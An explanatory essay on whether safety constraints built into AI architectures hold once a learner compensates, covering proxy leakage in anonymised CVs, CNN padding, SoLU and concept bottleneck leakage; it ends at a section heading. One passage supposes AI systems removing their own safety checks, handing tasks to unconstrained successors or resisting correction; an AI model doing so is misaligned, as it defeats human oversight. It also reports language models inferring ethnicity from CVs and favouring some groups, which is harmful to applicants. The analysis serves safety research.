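# Whether safety constraints built into an AI system's structure hold once the system can compensate for them

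## What a structural constraint is and how a learner can compensate for it

A structural constraint is a limit that designers place on an AI system through its architecture, training objective or decision rule. Developers can also limit a system by training it to imitate examples of good behaviour. Several proposals for safe AI rely on structural constraints because these might hold whatever the system has learned. It is an open question whether they still hold once a capable learner can compensate for what they took away.

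In hiring, for example, employers delete names from CVs so that a language model cannot favour one ethnic group over another. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave language models nameless CVs that still listed languages, hobbies and volunteering. The models identified the candidates' ethnicity with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) between 0.925 and 0.997.

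The models recovered the information the names would have provided, even though they never received the names. A *workaround* here means any way, intentional or not, that a system regains a function its designers meant to remove, whether the constraint formally stays in place or itself changes.

### Weights, architecture and bias

A neural network is a long formula. It takes in numbers that stand for words or pixels, does many rounds of arithmetic on them, and outputs numbers that a program interprets as a prediction or a choice. The *weights* are the adjustable numbers in the formula, and a large language model has billions of them. The *architecture* is the fixed part of the formula, which determines what operations happen, in what order, and which parts of the input each one can use. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower a score called the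 loss. The *training objective* defines that score. For a language model, the loss at first measures how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. A *decision rule* turns the network's outputs into actions. It may be a few lines of ordinary code that withhold an answer when the predicted harm passes a threshold.

Data alone never settle which formula is right. Infinitely many curves pass through the same ten points and disagree in between. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it end up with one of those curves rather than another. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, contrasts two ways of building such a bias, using polynomials (sums of powers of *x*, each with its own weight). A designer who expects a simple curve can forbid all the high powers. Or the designer can allow them and add a penalty that grows with the power *j*:

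loss = misfit to the data + Σ γ^j · w_j², with γ greater than 1

If the points lie on a line, the penalised polynomial comes out as a line, because higher terms would add to the penalty without improving the fit. If the points bend, the higher terms improve the fit by more than they add to the penalty, so training uses them. Wilson prefers penalising higher terms to prohibiting them, since real data are often more complicated than the designer expected. Enough data can outweigh the penalty, which helps with Wilson's goal of accurate prediction but is a weakness when the penalty is meant to be a safety limit.

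The difference between forbidding and penalising can be stated in terms of probability. A *prior* is the probability a learner gives to a hypothesis or behaviour before it sees the evidence, and the *support* of the prior is the set of hypotheses to which it gives more than zero. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe models in these terms, though they count over possible data sets rather than hypotheses. They point out that a model made only of straight lines "cannot even represent a quadratic function". As it sees more points from a curve, it becomes more certain of a wrong line. No amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero, but evidence can raise a very small one. Forbidding the high powers removes curves from the support, while penalising them keeps curves in the support but makes them unlikely.

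### For which weights does the property hold?

A *hard constraint* holds for every setting of the system's weights. A *soft bias* builds in a preference for some solutions, but enough data or training can outweigh that preference. Designers do not always say which they are offering. A good way to find out is to ask whether the promised property holds for all weights, for those that training usually finds, or only for the initial ones.

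Some engineering methods guarantee a property whatever the network's weights are. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer that forces a network's outputs to satisfy a set of linear limits, such as a ceiling on a weighted sum. It proves that the limits hold for every input and that the network keeps its general power to approximate functions. So a hard constraint need not make a system weak, but this also means the system can still do anything the limits do not cover. The common alternative is to penalise violations during training, but *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) notes that this guarantees nothing about the network in use. *HardNet++* instead corrects each output step by step until the violation falls below a chosen tolerance, though this is guaranteed only under certain mathematical conditions on the constraint.

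Symmetry illustrates the weaker cases. A network is *equivariant* under rotation if rotating the input simply rotates the output. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) offers a theorem to explain why training regularly produces symmetric structure in the weights. If the network as a whole is equivariant, then, under a technical condition, some choice of weights gives the same function with every layer equivariant too. The theorem does not guarantee that a given training run will find those weights.

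A property that is present only in the initial weights is an even weaker constraint. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) describes a network with rotational symmetry built into its design. After training on a robot-pushing task, its symmetry error was about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is about the size of the computer's rounding error, against 0.25 for an unconstrained network. The paper distinguishes this design from an ordinary block of weights whose starting values happen to respect the symmetry. Training can break the symmetry in such a block because nothing in the architecture preserves it.

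Most of the safety training that chatbots now receive yields at best a property of the weights that training usually produces. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to adjust the weights, makes some behaviors more likely and others less likely. It does not insert what *Against Coercion* (2026) calls "hard programmatic boundaries". The same is true of many limits that count as structural. A training objective changes which weights training is likely to produce, without removing any of the possible ones.

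### Broken constraints and misstated ones

A structural approach can fail because the system doesn't have the property the constraint was supposed to guarantee. For example, a network trained with a penalty for exceeding a limit can still exceed it in use. Convolutional networks, which are used for images, are designed so that shifting a picture shifts the network's response correspondingly, but according to Wilson, sampling errors cause them to lose some of this symmetry.

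A structural constraint can also fail to serve its purpose while it still holds. If someone gives the straight-line model *x*² as an extra input column, the model is still linear in its inputs for every setting of its weights, but it can now draw parabolas. The designer wanted to rule out curves but only required the model to be linear in its inputs. Because the constraint itself was misstated, checking that it holds won't reveal the problem.

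The CV experiments show how hard it can be to find the right quantity. When Tan and colleagues removed the cues from their CVs one kind at a time, one model's ethnicity score stayed high until they removed the language entries, when it fell from about 0.97 to 0.13. Because languages were the last cue removed, the test showed that they are sufficient for the inference but not whether they are necessary, so deleting languages as well as names might not be enough. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Name* by giving all 620 of their CVs the same language entry, English at a professional level, and varying only the prose about community work, activities and interests. Nine models still recovered the intended background at an average rate of 0.757. The rate was 1.000 with explicit cues and ranged from 0.086 to 0.690 with faint ones, depending on the model. An employer can delete a field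 by rule, but removing a cue from prose is harder because it is spread over sentences that also describe the candidate.

How much information about a protected attribute remains after it is deleted depends on the data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured this by training a second model to predict the attribute from everything else. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so random guessing scores 0.5. For gender, the AUC was 0.93 in census income records and 0.998 in chest images. For ethnicity in a data set on reoffending, it was only 0.69.

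One can try to restate the constraint. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, who works at a lending company, observes that postcodes, surnames and occupations can all carry the attribute that a lender has removed. Sharma's rule therefore names no column. It flags any feature for which some range of values contains too high a proportion of one group:

max over regions of X of P(group member | X in that region) ≥ T

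where T is a threshold that depends on how common the group is. This is much closer to what anti-discrimination law is after. It still examines one feature at a time, and Sharma acknowledges that several features can reveal together what none of them reveals alone.

A model that can regain the forbidden information may not use it. Tan and colleagues found that their models favoured CVs with Chinese and Caucasian male markers. Chen and Xiao found no detectable effect on hiring decisions, with differences between minority and Anglo candidates of less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale, but most of their models shortlisted every candidate, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. Evidence that a workaround is available is therefore weaker than evidence that it changes what a system does, though the two are often reported as the same.

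### The routes of compensation

The most ordinary way for a learner to compensate is through its trained weights. Training lowers the loss in any way the architecture allows. If a deleted input would have helped and can be reconstructed from other inputs, weights that reconstruct it achieve a lower loss, so training moves towards them. This doesn't require the system to have goals, or even to be trained on the task. Nobody trained the models in the CV studies to detect ethnicity, but they had already learned the link between speaking Tamil and being Indian from general text. Researchers have closely studied compensation through trained weights in concept bottlenecks, networks that must pass each prediction through a short list of human-readable concepts.

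A second way for a model to compensate is through its context, the text or other input it receives when in use. *In-context learning* is a model's adaptation to examples or information in its input, with no change to its weights. For example, a prompt can define an invented word, and the model will use it correctly a line later. This ability also comes from ordinary training, since a model predicts a document better if it picks up the document's conventions. When a developer makes some behaviour improbable in training, this sets a prior, and the context may supply evidence against it.

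A system may also be capable of *self-modification*, which means changing its own weights, code, memory, tools, goals or decision rule. A guarantee that covers every setting of the weights does not cover a system whose architecture has changed or whose safety check has been removed from the code. Answering the question *Which possible AI systems are relatively safe?* on the forum LessWrong, Jemal Young gave an informal list of features that might make a system safer, including "no self-improvement" and "no continual learning". Both features keep the system that the guarantee describes from changing.

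A limited system may also build or empower another agent that lacks the limit, either a subagent that works for it or a successor that replaces it. The original system's constraint can remain fully intact when this happens.

A system can modify itself or build other agents without having goals of its own. A coding assistant told to make its own software faster might remove a slow safety check, and a person might ask a restricted model to write the program for an unrestricted one. The stronger claim, which writers on the subject call instrumental pressure, is that a system would take these steps *because* the limit stands in its way, and that does require goals. *Against Coercion* attributes the conflict to systems that can reason and have goals extending into the future. A model that has only learned to reconstruct a missing column gives no evidence of such goals, so it would be a mistake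 to read the CV results as a small version of an AI resisting control.

### The hope and the worry

A structural constraint is meant to hold whatever values a system learns. Such a guarantee would be valuable because nobody can test those values in every situation the system will meet. However, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most attempts at "safety by design" either avoid neural networks or add assumptions that differ greatly from how developers train the leading models.

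The most developed current example is the Scientist AI of LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) describes agency as resting on affordances (what a system can do in the world), goal-directedness and intelligence, and proposes limiting the first two while pursuing the third. The system's core is a predictor that estimates how probable statements are. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain human claims rather than imitate them. Its training never rewards it for the effects its answers have on the world.

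Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this into a theorem. Call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind a safety check would still make some specified harm more likely than a set threshold allows. Sort all possible predictors into bands by their loss. Then

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training favours some over others, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. With invented numbers, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training could multiply that share by ten thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a hundred thousand. The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of danger, which random variation hardly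 ever produces. The case for a small C is that training contains no signal pointing towards harm.

Both are arguments about plausibility, and the theorem depends on them. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a goal-directed process might still arise inside the network and steer its answers on safety questions while its explanations stay coherent. They reply that this would still require the coordinated errors they consider rare. The guarantee concerns the weights that training is likely to find. Dangerous predictors remain in the support, so it is not a hard constraint in the sense above. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also says plainly that the case rests on assumptions.

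The worry is that a capable system will find gaps in its constraints. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, counts it as an open research question whether a system can be corrigible, that is, accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it, if it is capable enough to resist. *Chaining the evil genie*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how these discussions tend to go. Someone proposes a goal with a constraint, someone else finds a loophole, the same happens with each added constraint, and everyone concludes that the exercise is pointless. The essay objects that this conclusion assumes the chance of disaster stays above some high level however many constraints one adds. Perhaps it falls from 99% to 90% and then to 80%, in which case adding constraints is more like debugging. Those figures are illustrations, and the objection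 is strongest when each constraint needs its own workaround. Adding constraints helps much less if a single step, such as handing the task to an unconstrained successor, can remove several at once.

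## How trained weights find gaps in an architecture

Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss. These steps depend on the architecture and the data, but not on the designer's reasons for choosing that architecture, so the trained weights can exploit unintended gaps in it. This has happened in image recognition, in language models that Anthropic redesigned to be easier to interpret, and in networks that have to base their answers on human concepts.

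### Absolute position in convolutional networks

A convolutional network processes an image with a small grid of weights called a kernel, often 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 pixels. The kernel slides across the image. At each stop the network multiplies the pixels under the kernel by the kernel's weights and adds up the products, so one set of weights serves every location. In one dimension, with an input x and a kernel f of 2k + 1 weights, the output at position t is

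y[t] = Σ f[j] · x[t − j], for j from −k to k

Shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, which makes the operation equivariant to shifts. Many networks then apply *global pooling*, which keeps only the largest or the average response over the whole image. Neither depends on where the responses were, so it seemed that such a network could recognise a cat but not carry any information about which corner the cat was in.

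Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) showed in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* that a convolutional network can learn to detect where a patch is in an image. They placed an identical patch at either the top left or the bottom right of an image, and trained a network with one layer, one 5 by 5 kernel and global max pooling to tell the two apart. The network was right every time, whereas one that could not detect position would have been right half the time.

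The gap is at the edge of the image. When the kernel is centred on a border pixel, part of it extends past the image, and the designer has to decide what values go there. The usual choice, called "same" convolution, centres the kernel on every real pixel and fills the positions outside the image with zeros, known as *padding*. For example, a kernel of three weights can have a single non-zero weight that copies each value one place to the left. If the only bright pixel in a row of zeros is at the right-hand end, it moves one place and is still in the row when the network takes the maximum, but if it is at the left-hand end, it moves off the image and the maximum is zero. The pooled output therefore depends on which end the pixel was at, although the kernel applied the same weights at every position.

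Kayhan and van Gemert counted how many of a kernel's weights are ever applied to a given pixel. In the middle of a row, all of them are. With a five-weight kernel, the last pixel in a row gets only three under "same" convolution, which pads the image with zeros. It gets only one under "valid" convolution, which uses no padding and applies the kernel only where it fits entirely inside the image. Removing the zeros makes the problem worse, so they are not its root cause. "Full" convolution pads more widely and applies the kernel wherever it overlaps any pixel, so every pixel gets all five weights.

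This effect extends far from the border because deep networks stack many layers, and each layer widens the area of the image that can influence a given output. To measure how far, Kayhan and van Gemert put shrunken photographs in one of two corners of a black square and surrounded the square with wider and wider black margins. ResNet-18, a standard medium-sized image network, could still tell the corners apart with a margin of 128 pixels. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a common size for such networks, no pixel is more than 112 from an edge, so the network can get information about position anywhere in the picture.

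They also froze the convolutional weights and tested whether a classifier could read position from their output. With random weights, it could do so only fairly close to the border. With weights from ordinary training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it could do so farther from the border, even though nobody had trained those weights to locate anything.

Kayhan and van Gemert studied whether networks use position when the task doesn't call for it. They trained four-layer networks on small images of a red and a green block to say whether red was to the left of green. In the training images, the red-left pairs sat near the top and the green-left pairs near the bottom, so height predicted the answer just as well as left-right order did. They then tested the networks on images with the same arrangement and on copies with the heights swapped.

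| Convolution | Treatment of the border | Accuracy, heights as in training | Accuracy, heights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Same | Zeros | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Same, circular | Pixels from the opposite edge | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full | Wider band of zeros | 89.7% | 89.7% |

An accuracy of 0.2% is far below guessing, which means the "valid" networks had learned only height. Full convolution did equally well on both tests. It scored ten points lower than the "valid" networks on the familiar test, which is roughly how much the shortcut had added. Circular padding also removes the shortcut, but it wraps each picture around, which puts objects next to things they weren't beside in the original.

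In most networks, the repair only requires changing one padding setting, and a ResNet-50 took 15% longer to train with it. On ImageNet with only 50 images per class, accuracy rose from 26.4% to 31.1%. With all the images, the two designs performed about the same. This fits Kayhan and van Gemert's explanation that chance links between position and label mislead the network when data are scarce, but average out with more data.

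Full convolution doesn't make a network's output fully independent of shifts, because networks also lose some of that symmetry when they subsample, keeping only every second value. A ResNet-34 gave the same answer for two random shifts of a picture 87.6% of the time with "same" convolution and 90.1% with full convolution. Adding a blur before the subsampling raised this to 91.5%. Kayhan and van Gemert also point out that position is sometimes real evidence, since sofas tend to be low in a photograph and sky tends to be high. Whether the old networks were exploiting a loophole or just using information in the picture depends on the purpose of the constraint.

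### Neurons that people can read

The designers of convolutional networks left a gap without knowing it. The designers of SoLU, an activation function from the AI company Anthropic, added a gap themselves while trying to recover lost performance.

Large language models contain layers of units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. A model would be easier to understand if each neuron stood for one thing, but many respond to several. One neuron in an image network responded to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) favoured an explanation called the superposition hypothesis, which is that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern spread over many of them. The patterns overlap and can interfere, but any one feature is absent from most text, so interference is rare enough for the extra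 features to be worth having.

Elhage and colleagues set out to make such spreading costly. An activation function is the fixed step that turns a neuron's input into its output, and theirs was

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The part after the dot is the softmax function. It turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest. A neuron therefore keeps its value only if that value is much larger than the others in the layer. The inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) come out almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The bias is soft because the weights can still spread a feature over many neurons, although this weakens the signal.

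On its own, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after SoLU, hoping it would correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. LayerNorm is a standard operation that subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. With this addition, the performance loss disappeared, and at every size up to 50 billion weights the models performed like ordinary ones between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

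Some algebra explains part of the recovery. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor that multiplies the whole layer. The sum at the bottom of the softmax is such a factor, because it is the same for every neuron. So

LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x · exp(x))

with the multiplication done neuron by neuron. If a feature came out small because it was spread thinly, LayerNorm enlarges it again before the next layer receives it. The exponential remains, and it still favours large values over small ones, which may be why some features did settle on single neurons. But the shrinking itself survives only in the values between SoLU and LayerNorm, and those are the values the researchers inspected.

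To test whether the neurons had become more readable, Elhage and colleagues rated 660 of them without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, a rater spent a minute or two on about 20 passages that strongly activated it, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so SoLU accounts for only part of the increase.

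The researchers then compared the text that activated neurons before and after LayerNorm. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for it and found that weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after LayerNorm. The sorting was informal and unblinded and covered only that neuron, but the team had the same impression of the other neurons they looked at. The algebra also gives reason to expect this result if features were shrunk and later restored.

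Elhage and colleagues acknowledged a more serious problem with the ratings in a note added after publication. Raters saw only strong activations, but a neuron can respond to one thing when it fires strongly and to a mix of things when it fires weakly. Further experiments made the team doubt that strong activations are a good guide to weak ones, especially in a design like SoLU, which pushes strong activations to be clean. The rise from 35% to 60% may therefore mostly describe the part of each neuron's range that SoLU made cleaner, and anyone who looked only at that part could wrongly believe they had understood the model.

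Elhage and colleagues treat the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition. They attribute only part of the recovery to restored features, since LayerNorm may also have helped training as they originally hoped. They still consider SoLU an improvement because it let them interpret neurons in early layers where they had previously made almost no progress.

### Concept bottlenecks

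A concept bottleneck model is meant to provide a stronger guarantee than SoLU. One network estimates from a photograph of a bird whether named concepts apply, such as a striped belly or a pointed beak. A second network predicts the species from those estimates alone. A person can read the estimates, correct a wrong one and see how the prediction changes.

The estimates can be *soft*, meaning probabilities or other continuous scores, or *hard*, meaning a plain yes or no. Developers can train the two networks separately, one after the other, or jointly. In joint training the loss is

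λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the label)

where a small λ means that getting the concepts right counts for little.

*Leakage* occurs when the predicted concept carries more information about the label than the true concept does:

I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

Here c is the true concept, ĉ is the model's prediction of it, and y is the label. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the true shape of the beak narrows 200 species down to 50, but the model's number for the beak narrows them down to 10, the number must contain information about something besides the beak's shape.

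*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that could arise in a hospital where a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. Joint training can then encode some information about spread in the value for the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade also erases that information, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to the grade.

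### Concepts that should be useless

The clearest demonstrations use concepts that carry no information about the label. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Its only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and they had removed all the fours and fives from the data. Both concepts were always false, so the model should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

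Mahinpei and colleagues finished training the concept network before introducing the odd-or-even task, so nothing had rewarded it for passing on information about the label. The leak came from its soft scores, which depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". That distance depends partly on what the image looks like, and the second network learned to use it. Training the concept network separately from the final task therefore can't prevent this kind of leak.

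Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, reduced the problem to points on a plane. In their simplest data set, four clusters sit at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the concept is true of the upper two. The labels run 0, 1, 0, 1 from bottom to top, so knowing whether the concept is true doesn't help predict the label. But a soft score rises with height, so each cluster has its own range of scores, and a second model can learn which range goes with which label. In another data set the concept is false for every point, and their version of the digit test again used images that contained none of the concepts.

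Rounding the scores to yes or no stops the leak, but it also discards genuine uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built another data set, in which uncertainty is informative because for one of the two labels, nobody could tell whether the concept applies. To keep the uncertainty without the leak, they used Monte-Carlo dropout, which runs the concept network many times with random neurons switched off. They rounded each run's scores to yes or no and averaged the results. For comparison, they also averaged the unrounded scores.

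| Data set | Soft | Hard | Average of soft scores | Average of yes/no votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept unrelated to label | 0.856 | 0.495 | 0.837 | 0.497 |
| Concept never true | 0.981 | 0.474 | 0.979 | 0.487 |
| Odd or even digits | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.649 | 0.502 |
| Doubt is informative | 0.997 | 0.519 | 0.993 | 0.952 |

Averaging votes worked, but averaging soft scores leaked almost as much as before. The only difference is that votes are rounded before they are averaged. The tests are small and use simple networks, but the results are easy to interpret because the right answer for the first three rows is known to be about 0.5.

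Two other repairs failed. One was to give the model a spare, unlabelled slot for concepts missing from its list. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on artificial data in which the label depended on three independent concepts and the model had labels for only two. Without a spare slot, the model reached an AUC of 0.999, although the two labelled concepts support only 0.875, so its slots for those concepts were also carrying information about the third. With a spare slot, the labelled slots still carried that information, and the spare slot did not reliably pick it up. They also tested concept whitening, which forces the concept representations to be uncorrelated, but could still predict each concept from the slots meant for others. This is possible because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other nonlinearly.

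### Measuring the leak

A model's accuracy does not show how much it leaks. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of coloured shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and label correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the first model did as well as a label predictor trained on true concepts, but the second scored 67 percentage points lower. The second model's label predictions had depended on information other than the concepts, which the replacement removed.

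For each concept, Parisini and colleagues propose the score

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label, so that the score runs from 0 to 1. A companion score measures how much each predicted concept reveals about the *other* concepts. Both were close to zero for hard models, as they should be. Across eight data sets, the correlation between the label score and the damage done by inserting true concepts ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. An older measure was less consistent, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.82, and it gave high values even to hard models.

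The leakage scores fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero. They were higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when concepts were removed from the list, and in 7 of 9 when the second network was too simple for the task. More expressive concept values also leaked more.

Concept embedding models, a popular design that represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number, are an extreme case of that last cause. As Parisini and colleagues strengthened the training on concepts, the excess information disappeared from the concept probabilities, but the vectors, which the label predictor uses, carried more and more information about the other concepts. Someone who checked only the probabilities would have concluded that the problem was going away.

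Scoring concepts one at a time can also miss information that several of them carry only in combination. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) measure I(y; ĉ | c), the information all the predicted concepts together provide about the label once the true concepts are known. They estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and the predicted ones, then comparing their errors. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimate mostly moved in the right direction, but it was sometimes negative, which the true value cannot be. They have hardly tested it on other data.

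In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) use a test that doesn't require estimating information. They round a model's own concept probabilities to yes or no and feed them back in, which removes the decimals without changing any of the model's yes-or-no answers. They tried this on models that sorted cartoon robots into two types using concepts that other AI systems had chosen or labelled. Accuracy fell by about as much as when they put in the true concepts. Correcting every concept mistake lowered one standard model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, which is close to chance. When the concepts came from the rule that determined a robot's type, the same corrections raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%.

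### Was there ever a bottleneck?

These results suggest a fault in the original specification. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training objective requires each slot to contain enough information to predict its concept but does not stop it from containing other information. A slot that encoded the whole image would satisfy the objective. On this view, the models did what their objective required, and their designers had assumed a restriction that it did not include.

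Almudévar and colleagues added the missing requirement as a penalty. For a yes/no concept, the penalty pulls the slot towards one fixed value when the concept is true and another when it is false, so encoding anything else in the slot raises the loss. They measured how much the slots revealed about properties left off the concept list, as a percentage of the total uncertainty about those properties. They used MPI3D and Shapes3D, two data sets of images of simple objects, and the task in both was to name the shape.

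| Model | MPI3D: leaked information | MPI3D: task accuracy | Shapes3D: leaked information | Shapes3D: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.1% | 100.0% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 2.5% | 100.0% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 0.2% | 32.2% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% |

The strong penalty removed the leak and most of the performance, even though the models still recognised every concept correctly. Almost all of the ordinary model's performance on this task had therefore come through the leak. On Shapes3D, the weak penalty removed about six-sevenths of the leaked information without reducing accuracy. A small leak can support nearly the same performance as a large one, so an 80% or 90% reduction in leakage is little evidence that the bottleneck now constrains the model.

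The penalty was much less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday pictures, even the strongest setting reduced the leaked information only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it is difficult on varied data.

Their tables also include a model that rounds its concepts after computing the slots. On MPI3D, its slots held as much extra information as the ordinary model's, 28.2%, but its accuracy was only 24.2% because that information could not reach the label. Measuring only the slots would have made it look as leaky as the ordinary model, which got everything right.

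### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to prevent leakage is a mistake. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts must be inaccurate, and people won't use it. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. The leaked information has to supply what the concepts leave out, and the information about each concept has to stay in a known place, so that a correction changes that concept and nothing else.

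The proposed method adds a term to the loss that penalises the model if it gets the label wrong when all its predicted concepts are replaced with the true ones. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on bird photographs with 22 labelled concepts, in a model that also had 500 unlabelled slots. It identified the species 73.3% of the time, against 47.6% for a model without leakage, and recognised the concepts about equally well (average AUC of 0.937 and 0.939). Correcting its predicted concepts improved its answers. For a typical species, about four of the five largest weights were the same as in the model without leakage, compared with only two when the extra term was left out.

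This refutes the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but it is a weaker defence of the explanations. The comparison covers only the five largest weights, and 500 small weights can together outweigh them. Since the unlabelled slots are the main difference between the models, they presumably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy, and nobody can interpret them. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain a prediction in any model, leaky or not. That is true of explaining why a bird belongs to its species. But a model that receives only 22 yes/no concepts gives a complete account of what determined its answer, and the leaky model does not.

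Researchers also disagree about whether successful corrections are good evidence. Parisini and colleagues found that, in some concept embedding models, the vector that a correction switches in carries more information about the label than the one it replaces, so the answer can improve because of this leaked information. This doesn't apply to Espinosa Zarlenga's main example, where a correction changes a single number.

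Skirzyński and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about relying on leaks to replace missing concepts. In one of their tests, 40% of the robots had a type of foot that was absent from training and from the concept list. Three of the architectures could pass extra image information to the label predictor, but none beat an ordinary network with no concepts. In the concept embedding model, the vectors encoded the shape of the unfamiliar feet, and a classifier trained on robots with those feet could identify it with 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on familiar robots was between 30% and 90% accurate. The leaked information was in a form that the label predictor had never learned to use. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can cause trouble when conditions change, but regards this as a general weakness of neural networks.

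### Repairs that worked and repairs that moved the gap

Full convolution and rounding both act on what the later part of the network receives, whatever the weights are. Kernels cannot make a full convolution drop pixels at the image's edge, and a concept network cannot pass on decimals once its outputs are rounded to yes or no. The repairs that failed restricted something else. Whitening removed correlation, but the label predictor could use other kinds of dependence. Stronger training on concepts improved the probabilities in embedding models, but their label predictor uses the vectors. SoLU shrank spread-out features, but the LayerNorm after it could enlarge them again. The penalty of Almudévar and colleagues acts on the right quantity, but only as a soft bias, and its success ranged from complete on artificial images to slight on photographs.

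Closing a gap hurts performance if the task needs the information that came through it. Full convolution lost little accuracy because recognising objects mostly doesn't depend on where they are. The strict bottleneck did very badly on MPI3D because the concepts held far too little of the information the task needed. Such losses push designers, as well as weights, towards reopening the gap. Elhage and colleagues note that companies already spent millions of dollars on training a large model and would be reluctant to spend millions more on one that is easier to interpret but performs no better. With that in mind, they looked for a version of SoLU that didn't reduce performance, and the version they found let the hidden features back in.

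A constrained model that performs exactly as well as an unconstrained one should therefore raise suspicion. The excluded information may never have been needed, or it may still be getting through. Swapping the heights of the coloured blocks and removing the fours and fives could distinguish these explanations, because a model that obeyed the constraint would have had a predictable score in both tests. Nobody had such a test for SoLU because there was no list of the features that should have been present.

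Even when each concept is rounded to yes or no, many concepts together can reveal more about the label than any one of them does. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of digit images and used the side each image fell on as a hard concept with no human meaning. With one such concept, a model correctly judged whether a digit was odd or even 56% of the time, and with a hundred, 78%. This isn't leakage by the definition above, because each answer gives only the side of the boundary the image is on. A designer who wants to limit what reaches the label also has to limit the number of concepts and check what they reveal together.

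## What happens to soft biases and exact symmetries as data and scale grow

Some designers build soft biases that training can remove. *ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes an image network that starts with a strong preference for nearby parts of the picture and can lose it layer by layer, so the researchers could measure which layers kept it after training. Training cannot remove an exact symmetry, because no setting of the weights can break it. Researchers disagree about whether exact symmetries are still worth building in when data and computing power are plentiful.

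### A convolution that training can undo

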